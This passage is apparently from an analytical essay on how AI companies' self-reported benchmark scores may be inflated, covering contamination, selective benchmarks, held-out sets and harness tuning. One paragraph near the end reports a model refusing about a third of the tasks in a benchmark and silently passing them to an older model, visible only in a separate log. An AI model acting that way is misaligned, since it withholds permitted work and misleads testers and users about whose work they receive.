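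None of the 43 articles that introduced a new method concluded that it was worse than the existing ones. Roughly a third claimed that the new method was more accurate in general, and another third that it was about as accurate but had some other advantage, such as speed. The rest claimed only that it performed about as well as the others. Of the 12 articles without a new method to promote, five named no clear winner.

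Unpublished failures could explain much of this. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that all have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One gets a good result by luck, and one adjusts the method until it does well on the data at hand. Both of these teams publish, so readers see only two favourable papers.

They recommend more neutral comparisons, done mainly to compare methods and by authors who have no favourite. One could also take a paper that introduces a new method and look only at how it ranks the older ones, as the blogger did with Bowtie. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that authors may run their competitors' methods without much care, so such rankings are less reliable than those from a study devoted to comparison.

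The same method works on AI companies' launch tables. For example, Anthropic and Meta both reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench. Meta had no obvious reason to favour Opus 5 over Sol, so its result makes Anthropic's claim more credible, even though the two companies reported very different scores.

### When somebody else repeats the comparison

If a new method really is better, it should also win when people with no stake in it run the test. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues checked this in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021). They looked at programs that clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA.

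Suppose a team introduces method B and reports that it beats the older method A. Later, another team introduces method C and compares it with both. The second team wants C to perform best but has no reason to favour B over A, so its paper contains a neutral comparison of A and B. Buchka and colleagues found 27 relevant papers and looked for pairs of methods that had been compared both by the team introducing one of them and in a neutral comparison. They analysed the results once by paper and once by the individual comparisons within papers.

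| How often the newer method won | In the paper that introduced it | In later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Counting separate comparisons | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win about half of the neutral comparisons, so 64.3% suggests that the field made progress. But it is much less than a reader would expect after seeing the authors win 18 times out of 19.

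Selective publication can make new methods win more often in their own papers than in later neutral comparisons, even if nobody rigs a test. Suppose each new method has a 64% chance of beating an older one in a fair comparison, and researchers abandon any method that loses. Every published paper will then report a win, but the new methods will win only 64% of later neutral comparisons.

The figures are also rough. Many comparisons shared papers or methods, so Buchka and colleagues couldn't calculate ordinary margins of error. The person who extracted the results knew which ones came from a method's own authors, and some charts were hard to read. The count doesn't show how large each win was.

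Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, investigated the causes of such gaps. They took two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task, and reproduced the original results. They then tested each method on the data, and against the competitors and metrics, that the other method's developers had chosen. Three of the four methods did worse after the swap, mainly because the data sets were different.

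One of the pairs sorts cancer patients into groups by their molecular data. The PINSPlus paper tested its method on 34 cancer data sets against three competitors, while the NEMO paper used ten data sets and nine competitors. Both took their data from the same public archive but processed it differently. Only one competitor, SNF, appeared in both papers, and it could sort patients into at most 5 groups in one and 15 in the other.

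Nießl and colleagues don't attribute all of this to self-interest, because authors know their own method and field best and may choose data accordingly. The experiment covers only four papers, largely because few authors had published code that could reproduce their results. Those four were unusually open, so they may not be typical.

These percentages may not hold for AI companies. A company has much more money at stake than a statistician publishing a paper, but outsiders also test its models much sooner, often within days of a launch.

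### The benchmarks companies choose for launches

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark highlighted in the main announcements of 139 AI model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

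Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks on which they scored their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created itself. The practice seems to be growing, since 19 of the 36 were published in 2025.

At least 110 of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used were made by someone else, because there were only 36 self-made benchmarks in total. A company can produce a favourable table without writing its own test, for example by running its model on thirty existing benchmarks and showing only the eight on which it did best. Some self-made benchmarks are also widely used by other developers. SWE-bench Verified and SimpleQA, both released by OpenAI, were among the 15 most popular benchmarks across all the developers.

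Companies also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and its makers present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, Alibaba called it a test of "text" in one place, and xAI switched from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". When two companies make claims about reasoning, one could be using a programming test and the other science questions.

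These figures show how often companies use their own benchmarks and labels, not whether the benchmarks are biased. Baack and colleagues didn't count how often the makers came first, and such a count would be hard to interpret. A company publishes results when it has a new model, which is often the best available for a few weeks and so would win many fair tests too. Measuring bias would require comparing the company's rank on its own test with its rank on neutral tests of the same skill, using the same models at the same time.

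The study also covers only one year and leaves out the longer technical documents where companies report more results. The announcements still matter because they are what most customers and journalists see.

### CursorBench

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. Customers can choose among models from several companies, including Cursor's own, so Cursor needs to know which ones work well in its product. It built CursorBench to find out, and described it publicly on 11 March 2026. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that the tasks come from a tool that traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. The requests came from Cursor's own engineers at work.

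This makes the tasks realistic for Cursor. Epoch AI describes them as ambiguous jobs that involve several files, such as finding a bug, planning a change or reviewing code. But the tasks come from one company's work, and they are private, so outsiders can't run them.

About a week later, Cursor used the benchmark to launch its own model, Composer 2. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Composer 2 scored just over 60% and came third, behind only one rival model, GPT-5.4, which took the top two places at its high and medium settings. Cursor said that Composer 2 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

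The next version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2%, again just behind two rivals at their highest settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also gives results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, which allow a rough check. On the firm's index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 also came behind two rivals at high settings, both running in other harnesses. But when Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in Cursor's harness, Composer 2.5 beat both.

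So Composer ranked similarly on CursorBench and on an outside test, which is decent evidence that CursorBench didn't greatly inflate its ranking. The results also suggest that Composer suits Cursor's harness especially well, which is useful to Cursor's customers but is weaker evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

In April 2026 SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it later bought the company. This changed Cursor's interests, because SpaceX now owned both the benchmark Cursor had built to compare its suppliers and one of those suppliers.

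In July 2026 the two companies launched Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, left out the model's CursorBench score. In a footnote, Cursor explained that an earlier copy of its own code had accidentally been included in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the test. It said the size of the advantage was unclear, and that it had removed the code for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

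Training on Cursor's code could help a model with these tasks. Suppose a task asks an agent to add a button to Cursor's settings page, and a Cursor engineer added that button in April. If the training data included a copy of the code from May, that copy may have contained the finished button. Even a copy without the answer would have trained the model on the names of the files and how they fit together.

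Cursor was right to leave out the score and deserves credit for explaining why. It also put a notice about the advantage on the CursorBench 3.2 page. Outsiders could hardly have found the problem, because the code and tasks were private.

However, removing the code doesn't remove every advantage. Grok 4.5's training also deliberately included trillions of tokens (pieces of text) of Cursor data, much of it about how programmers work with agents in Cursor. CursorBench takes its tasks from the same kind of work sessions. Training on this data is practice for the test rather than a leak, and it probably makes the model better for people who use Cursor, but it still gives Grok an advantage over models whose developers don't have the data.

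### What happened when the tasks changed

Cursor later replaced much of the benchmark. Version 4.0 introduced long problems about editing, investigating and reorganising code. Scores fell sharply, apparently most for Composer 2.5.

| Model | Score on an earlier version | Score on 4.0 | Fall in odds of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 27.7% | 4.5 times |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 47.7% | 24.1% | 2.9 times |
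| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 46.9% | 25.2% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 37.6% | 16.0% | 3.2 times |

The odds are the number of passes for each failure. Comparing odds is fairer than comparing points, because a model with a higher score has more points to lose. Composer 2.5's odds fell from 1.7 to 0.4. If they had fallen only as much as Sonnet's, Composer 2.5 would have scored about 37% on the new version.

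One possible explanation is that Cursor had tuned Composer 2.5 to the kind of task in the old version, perhaps without meaning to. Another is that Composer, a cheap model, was never good at long jobs, which the old version hardly tested. The comparison is imperfect because Composer's earlier score comes from its launch and the others come from version 3.2, which had some added problems. The fall is a reason to be cautious about the old score, but it doesn't show that anyone rigged the test.

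Cursor's new owner has not dominated the new version either. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) shows the 4.0 results as of 16 November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 60.4% at its high setting. LLMReference warns that the table compares models as they run inside Cursor and doesn't identify a neutral winner.

CursorBench 4.1 changed some problems and gave agents more time. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort fell from 24.6% to 23.0%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at its minimal setting fell from 24.3% to 21.3%. A CursorBench score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number, as is a Terminal-Bench score.

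### Did OpenAI drop a benchmark because a rival was winning?

A company can also influence comparisons by choosing when to criticise a benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing the benchmark and judging about 30% of its tasks to be broken. Critics accuse OpenAI of rejecting the test because a rival was doing well on it.

The timing gives the charge some support. The broken tasks had been faulty since Scale AI built the benchmark, so the faults were there in February as well as in July. OpenAI knew what to look for, because it had just found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, and it could have carried out a full audit before recommending the replacement.

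But the faults are real whatever OpenAI's motive, and outsiders can check them. OpenAI had also retired its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

The timing could also have an innocent explanation. The best score had reached 80.3%, which a model could get only by passing dozens of the broken tasks. Scores that high are a good reason to inspect a test, whichever company is in the lead. If a rival happens to be leading, an honest audit will come out at the same time as a self-serving one would.

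OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing every model's score on only the sound tasks. Suppose a rival leads by 10 points on the full benchmark, or 73 of its 731 tasks. If the two models were equally good on the sound tasks, the rival must have passed 73 more of the roughly 219 broken ones, a lead of 33 points on those tasks. That seems unlikely unless it had memorised the original solutions. Removing the broken tasks would therefore probably not erase a large lead, but it might erase a lead of 2 or 3 points.

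An accurate audit can still be part of a biased pattern. If a company audits only the benchmarks it is losing, the public will learn about the faults in those but not in the ones it is winning. One audit can't reveal this pattern. It would be more informative to see whether OpenAI publishes equally harsh audits of tests on which its own models lead.

### Evidence that companies report fairly

The main evidence on the other side is Epoch AI's check of eight published GPQA-Diamond scores, which found no significant differences from its own runs. Seven of the scores came from the models' developers, and the eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

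| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |

Six of the seven developers reported a slightly higher score than Epoch AI measured. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so this could easily be chance. The average difference is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. Any typical exaggeration is therefore unlikely to exceed about 3 points.

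Epoch AI has a tie to the industry because OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark, but anyone with access to the models can repeat this check. A more serious limitation is that the check covers only one model per company on one public multiple-choice test. Developers have little room to choose a favourable harness on such a test, and others would soon notice a false score. The results suggest that companies usually report such scores accurately, but the check did not test whether companies design their own benchmarks fairly.

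GDPval is better evidence on that question. OpenAI built it to test models on real tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a slide presentation. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI launched the benchmark in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. Experts rated its work as at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases, compared with 38.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

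OpenAI reported that Claude was especially good at appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at accuracy. OpenAI could have scored accuracy alone, which would have been easy to defend and would have helped GPT-5. It published the overall preferences instead, which is strong evidence that it didn't design the test to make sure its model won.

GDPval could still have been biased in OpenAI's favour. If Claude's true lead had been 13 points and OpenAI's choice of tasks had helped GPT-5 by 4, Claude would still have won by 9. Coming second also hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, because GDPval supported the company's wider claim that AI models were getting close to professionals. And examples like this one can't show how often makers lose, since a company that loses on its own test may not publish it.

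The other common counterexample, FrontierCode 2.0, is weaker. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in October 2026 to measure whether a software project's maintainer would accept an agent's changes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported that the model scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. But Anthropic chose which models to compare and published the results to promote Fable. Unless the comparison included Cognition's own models, Fable's lead doesn't show that Cognition lost on its own benchmark.

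Any advantage for Cognition more likely comes from the style of the tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that the first version's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and that agents have to infer what the maintainer wants. This is a reasonable choice, because many programmers give agents short instructions. It also favours a company that has spent years building an agent for customers who write that way, and a table that ranks only the underlying models wouldn't show that advantage.

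## Held-out questions and independent judges

A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, and it can't choose tasks that suit its model if somebody else writes the test. A benchmark can have one of these protections without the other. Cursor, for example, kept its tasks secret but wrote them itself. An outsider might write a fair test but post it online, which lets every developer train on it.

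### Running a test on secret questions

Suppose an association of accountants writes 400 bookkeeping questions, checks the answers and randomly splits the questions in half. It publishes one half so that developers can see what the test is like, and keeps the other half, the held-out test, on its own computers. If a model's weights are public, the association can run the model on those computers offline, without leaking the held-out questions.

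A closed model runs only on its developer's machines, so the association has to send the developer every question. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that each request gives the developer a chance to log the question, whereas a student leaving an exam remembers only a little of it. The association never sends the answer key, but anyone with the log could work out the answers. The usual safeguard is a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to store the questions. The association should also turn off web search, because searching for a question reveals it to others.

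NIST avoids the problem in its tests of face-recognition software. Vendors hand over their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the vendors never see. AI companies are much less willing to hand over the weights of their best models.

Once a model has taken both halves, the association can compare the scores:

$$\text{public score} - \text{held-out score} = \delta + c + \text{chance}.$$

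Here $\delta$ is the difference in difficulty between the halves and $c$ is what the model gained from exposure to the public half. A random split keeps $\delta$ close to zero. If different people wrote the two halves, the association can estimate $\delta$ by giving both to people who have seen neither. If these people score 80% on the public half and 76% on the other, $\delta$ is about 4 points. A model that scores 86% and 74% has a gap of 12 points, so exposure accounts for about 8 of them. But with 200 questions in each half, the margin of error on the model's gap is also about 8 points, so this method misses small leaks.

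### ARC-AGI's three sets

ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, divides them into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation sends the semi-private tasks to AI companies that have agreed not to keep them, and accepts that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which decide the final ranking in a Kaggle contest.

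The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 tasks in each of its semi-private and private sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The first version had only 100 private tasks, and ARC Prize conceded after its 2024 contest that those tasks hadn't changed since 2019.

The foundation also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so if the gap narrows over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked as well. A small gap could mean either that both sets are clean or that both are compromised.

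Some open-source entries from outside developers can earn a verified score only if their public and semi-private scores roughly agree. The permitted gap is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit looks too strict. If each set were 120 random tasks, a system that could solve half of all such tasks would exceed the limit by chance more than half the time. ARC Prize has matched the sets for difficulty, which should help, but a system can still do better on one set by chance.

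The 15-point limit is too loose for low scores, since a system with 15% on the public tasks and 0% on the semi-private ones would pass. ARC Prize says the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3 are harder, so semi-private scores should be higher. Yet *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) lists 13.33% on the public tasks and only 7.78% on the semi-private ones for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance or practice on the public tasks could explain this gap, which is well within the limit.

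Scores on the semi-private tasks have risen very fast. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player isn't told the rules or the goal. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led ARC-AGI-3 in December with 81.2% on the foundation's standard harness.

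Companies receive the semi-private tasks every time ARC Prize tests their models, so the tasks could have leaked. On the private ARC-AGI-2 set, the winning contest score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and all the winning programs can run offline. These programs aren't the commercial models, but they show that a system can reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2 without having seen the tasks, which makes Opus 5's 90.4% much less suspicious. Similarly, the winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%.

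### Writing the hidden half later

Many older benchmarks have no secret questions, but researchers can write a held-out set afterwards, as Scale AI did for GSM8K with GSM1k. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) calls such a set a retro-holdout and proposes checks on whether it matches the original. Neither people nor a program trained for the task should be able to tell the new questions from the old. Models trained before the original came out should also score equally well on both sets. Those models can't have seen either set, so the gap between their two scores estimates $\delta$.

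Researchers wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and tried this "retro-holdout" on 20 models. Some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. The largest of 20 gaps is usually due partly to chance, so 16 points probably overstates how much that model's original score was inflated. They also released the new questions, so others can check how well they match the originals, but future models could be trained on them.

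### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, and many people saw this as a leap in mathematical ability.

Most of them didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the terms. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it agreed to produce 300 problems for OpenAI. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results.

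Epoch AI's contract limited what it could say about the arrangement, and it publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support only around the time of the o3 announcement. It hadn't clearly told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems about that support. The story spread in January 2025 through a LessWrong discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and Meyer (2025) covered it for the business press in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

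In the LessWrong discussion, Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on being open with the contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a holdout set OpenAI hadn't seen would allow independent checks.

The promise not to train on the problems and the holdout set both offered less protection than they seemed to. A company can keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which also inflates the score. The holdout set didn't exist yet, as Effective Altruism Forum user bruce pointed out by linking to a statement from Epoch AI's lead mathematician. The planned set would have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

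Even a finished set of 50 held-out problems would reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model scored 25% on 250 problems that its developer had seen and 15% on 50 that it hadn't. The 10-point gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

OpenAI said that it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and little time had passed between the delivery of the problems and the announcement. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it measured about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test in December. This gap doesn't show that access to the problems helped, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and allowed it more computation.

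The Decoder reported that Epoch AI had promised to tell contributors at the start of future projects who was funding the work, who could see the problems and what those people could use the problems for. This would help contributors, but the funder would still have access that its rivals lack.

Newer models have made the original dispute less important. Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of even harder problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Access to the solutions could explain that score only if OpenAI had nearly all of them. Astra had also helped solve open problems in mathematics, which had no answer key.

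### What secrecy costs

Faults in a private test could last for years because outsiders can't read the questions and correct them. FutureHouse found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered the public tasks.

Whoever holds the questions also gains power over developers, because they decide whose models to test. ARC Prize selects models at its own discretion and generally requires that a commercial API earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to make its model useful for more than one test. This rule is sensible, but it makes a verified score harder for a small company to get. The holder may also have interests of its own. Scale AI, which ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards with undisclosed questions, also sells data to AI developers.

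Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, answer keys, marking rules and the method for combining results. The design covers the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. For a bookkeeping test, the association would hide the 200 questions but publish its definition of bookkeeping, the skills tested and any studies of whether high-scoring models make fewer mistakes in real accounts.

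Part of their argument comes from economics. If a developer knows that payroll counts for half the marks, it has a reason to concentrate on payroll. If the association instead announces that a coin toss will decide whether payroll or tax counts for half, a developer that wants to avoid a bad result has to work on both. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Ederer and colleagues in which such uncertainty can work better than the best fully open scheme. The result holds only if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the tester about its own strengths. Openness can work better under other assumptions, especially if developers respond to a known test by improving their models rather than gaming it.

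Their main precedent is the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI benchmarks rarely come with evidence of that kind, so publishing their design would be an improvement even if the questions stayed secret.

The proposal's weakness is that it keeps the answer keys and marking rules secret. A good definition of bookkeeping doesn't help if the key lists 9,000 when the correct answer is 3,000. A private test therefore needs outside experts who can inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. The holder could also release questions it no longer uses, so that others could check its past work.

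### Separating the judge from the builder

A secret test can still favour the organisation that wrote it. Statisticians have the same problem, because people who invent a method often also create the artificial data they test it on. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026) propose separating the two jobs. An inventor would run a new method on a shared collection of tests and compare its results with those others had already computed. Anyone adding a test would submit it separately, and reviewers would examine it as closely as they would a new method.

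This means the inventor no longer chooses the data or runs the competitors, which removes two opportunities for bias. Somebody still has to assemble the first collection. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that researchers with opposing views could do it together, or that one group could write the tests while another prepares the methods. In AI, ten rival companies could each contribute a tenth of a bookkeeping test, though they might agree to leave out tasks on which all their models do badly.

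A neutral tester can also be unfair by accident if its staff know one company's model better than the rest. Weber and colleagues recommend that a neutral group be about equally familiar with every method or bring in the developers of each. They also recommend that the group include every available method, or state its criteria for leaving some out and justify omitting any widely used ones.

Blinding helps wherever a person judges a model's work. If two experts disagree about whether a ledger is acceptable, a third can decide without knowing which model produced it. An expert may still recognise a model by its style.

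Fixing the rules in advance stops a tester from choosing them based on the results. ARC Prize publishes its testing policy, uses a single run without averaging, and promises to publish a result within 30 days of a model's release, or of the test if the model is already public. A sponsor therefore can't make it withhold a poor score. But these rules only help if the tester follows them. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists runs that cost between $17,332 and $49,791. The foundation may have had good reasons to spend more on an important model, but a reader of the policy wouldn't expect it to.

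### How much tuning to allow

Inviting developers to tune their own entries raises the question of how much tuning to allow. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to its low scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol with two API features switched on. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, condensed long conversations so the model could continue.

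According to The Decoder, Chollet answered that developers may not use a harness built for the benchmark or one that contains knowledge of its format. They may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the features that the model's developer designed for long tasks.

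| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with those that Faisal gives for the other three. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 with the adapters. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on its reasoning setting, but from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The standard harness therefore seems to measure, in large part, how well a model keeps notes. The adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use the developer's own features.

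Harnesses built for the benchmark can raise scores even more. Zeng and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with their own harness, against 13.33% in ARC Prize's test. When the model scored below 80 on a game, they reran that game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize hasn't verified the score, and results on public games can't show how well the harness would do on new ones.

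Database companies have had a similar argument. In 1988 several of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council, or TPC, to set common rules for measuring how fast their systems handle business transactions. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature mainly to raise its score on a TPC test. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules. The TPC then banned "benchmark specials", features that a company builds mostly to do well on a test.

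The TPC decides whether a feature is a benchmark special by asking whether the company documents and supports it, whether ordinary customers can use it, and whether it works only because the test is simpler than real business. Chollet uses similar reasoning to distinguish general settings from custom harnesses. Both rules are hard to apply to training, where a developer may add a million bookkeeping exercises that help customers and also happen to resemble the test.

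Under the TPC's rules, a company runs the test itself, but an independent auditor certified by the council must approve the result. The company must also publish a full report of the equipment, settings and prices, which competitors can challenge. This lets the people who know a system best tune it while others check their work. The company pays the auditor, so the public report is very important, because rivals have good reason to read it closely.

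### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes a comparable rule for AI coding tests: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each published score, the company would explain how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed. It would also list the details that the tests require but the instructions leave out, describe the precautions against leaks and state the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the company would publish a second score for those alone.

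Outsiders can't work out such a score for SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI didn't publish a list of the tasks it judged broken. Ganhotra makes the same complaint about OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified.

Ganhotra wants companies to follow this rule for internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had chosen and checked the tasks. OpenAI could keep the tasks secret and still publish how many there are, where they came from and how many its reviewers rejected. These details wouldn't prove that the test was fair, since OpenAI would be supplying them, but they would give an outside auditor specific statements to check.

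### Who pays the testers

Much of the money for independent testing comes from the companies being tested. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Five leading AI companies are among the donors to ARC Prize, which used their first donations to develop ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also accepts free computing and API credits. NIST is an exception because the US government funds it.

ARC Prize has rules to limit its donors' influence. It names them publicly, gives them no special access to its secret tasks and doesn't let them delay results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. A panel of academics reviews the methods but not every result. The foundation also has less reason to favour any one company when five competitors fund it than it would if only one did, although all five might prefer a test that makes AI look impressive.

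Testers also depend on the companies for access. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning setting because it had too little time before publication. Safeguards can also change which model a tester is measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs, and handed them to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work.

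The same article describes how a company's data policy prevented a test. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reserved the right to keep customers' requests for 30 days to detect misuse, so ARC Prize declined to expose its secret tasks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic introduced an option with Fable 5.1 that it described as equivalent to zero retention. ARC Prize had little power to force that change by itself, but paying customers had also objected to the policy because they wanted the same protection for their own data.

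## Testing with altered versions of the same questions

Keeping a test secret takes computers, staff and agreements with developers. A cheaper defence against memorised answers is to alter questions that are already public. For example, the bookkeeping question about prepaid rent can become a template in which a business pays a given amount on the first of a given month for a year's rent or insurance. If $m$ of the 12 months paid for fall in the same calendar year as the payment, the right answer is the amount times $m/12$. A computer can draw new values and calculate the answer for each version. If a dentist pays 18,000 on 1 May for a year's insurance, 12,000 of it belongs in that year's accounts, and a model that has only memorised "3,000" will get the question wrong.

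Software questions have no such formula, but researchers can get the new answers by running the program. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes a system in which a language model changes the logic of public code. The system then runs the changed code and uses the resulting values as the new answer key.

### What to change

Researchers call these changes perturbations, and the meaning of a lower score depends on what they changed. New names, numbers or wording should make little difference to someone who can solve the original. An irrelevant addition, such as a remark that the shop repainted its door in November, should also make little difference, though the solver has to recognise that it is irrelevant.

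Other changes look small but require a different solution. Suppose the shop pays 12,600 on 1 April for a year's rent, and the monthly rent rises by 10% after six months. The first six months cost 1,000 each and the rest 1,100 each, so 9,300 belongs in this year's accounts. A model that applies the old formula will answer 9,450.

Questions can be altered in many other ways. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists adding typing errors, moving the same mathematics to another setting, and making the problem unsolvable. Studies that claim to make the same change often make it slightly differently, so their results are hard to compare. *perturber* (2026) therefore offers 68 standard changes that any study can apply.

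### Average, spread and consistency

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model solves a randomly drawn version of item $i$. If there are $n$ items and the model's results on different versions are independent, then

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac1n\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}, \qquad \text{share right in all } k \text{ versions} = \frac1n\sum_i p_i^k.$$

The spread is the standard deviation of the score from one version of the whole test to the next.

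Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, each in five versions. A model always solves 60 of the items and has an independent 50% chance of solving each version of the other 40. Its mean accuracy is 80%, but its chance of solving all five versions of any one of those 40 items is $1/32$, so it solves every version of only about 61 items ($60 + 40/32$).

The drop is the score on the original questions minus the mean score on the altered versions. In this example the spread is 3.2 points. Even if the model had never seen the original questions, its score on them could easily be 6 points above or below that mean by chance.

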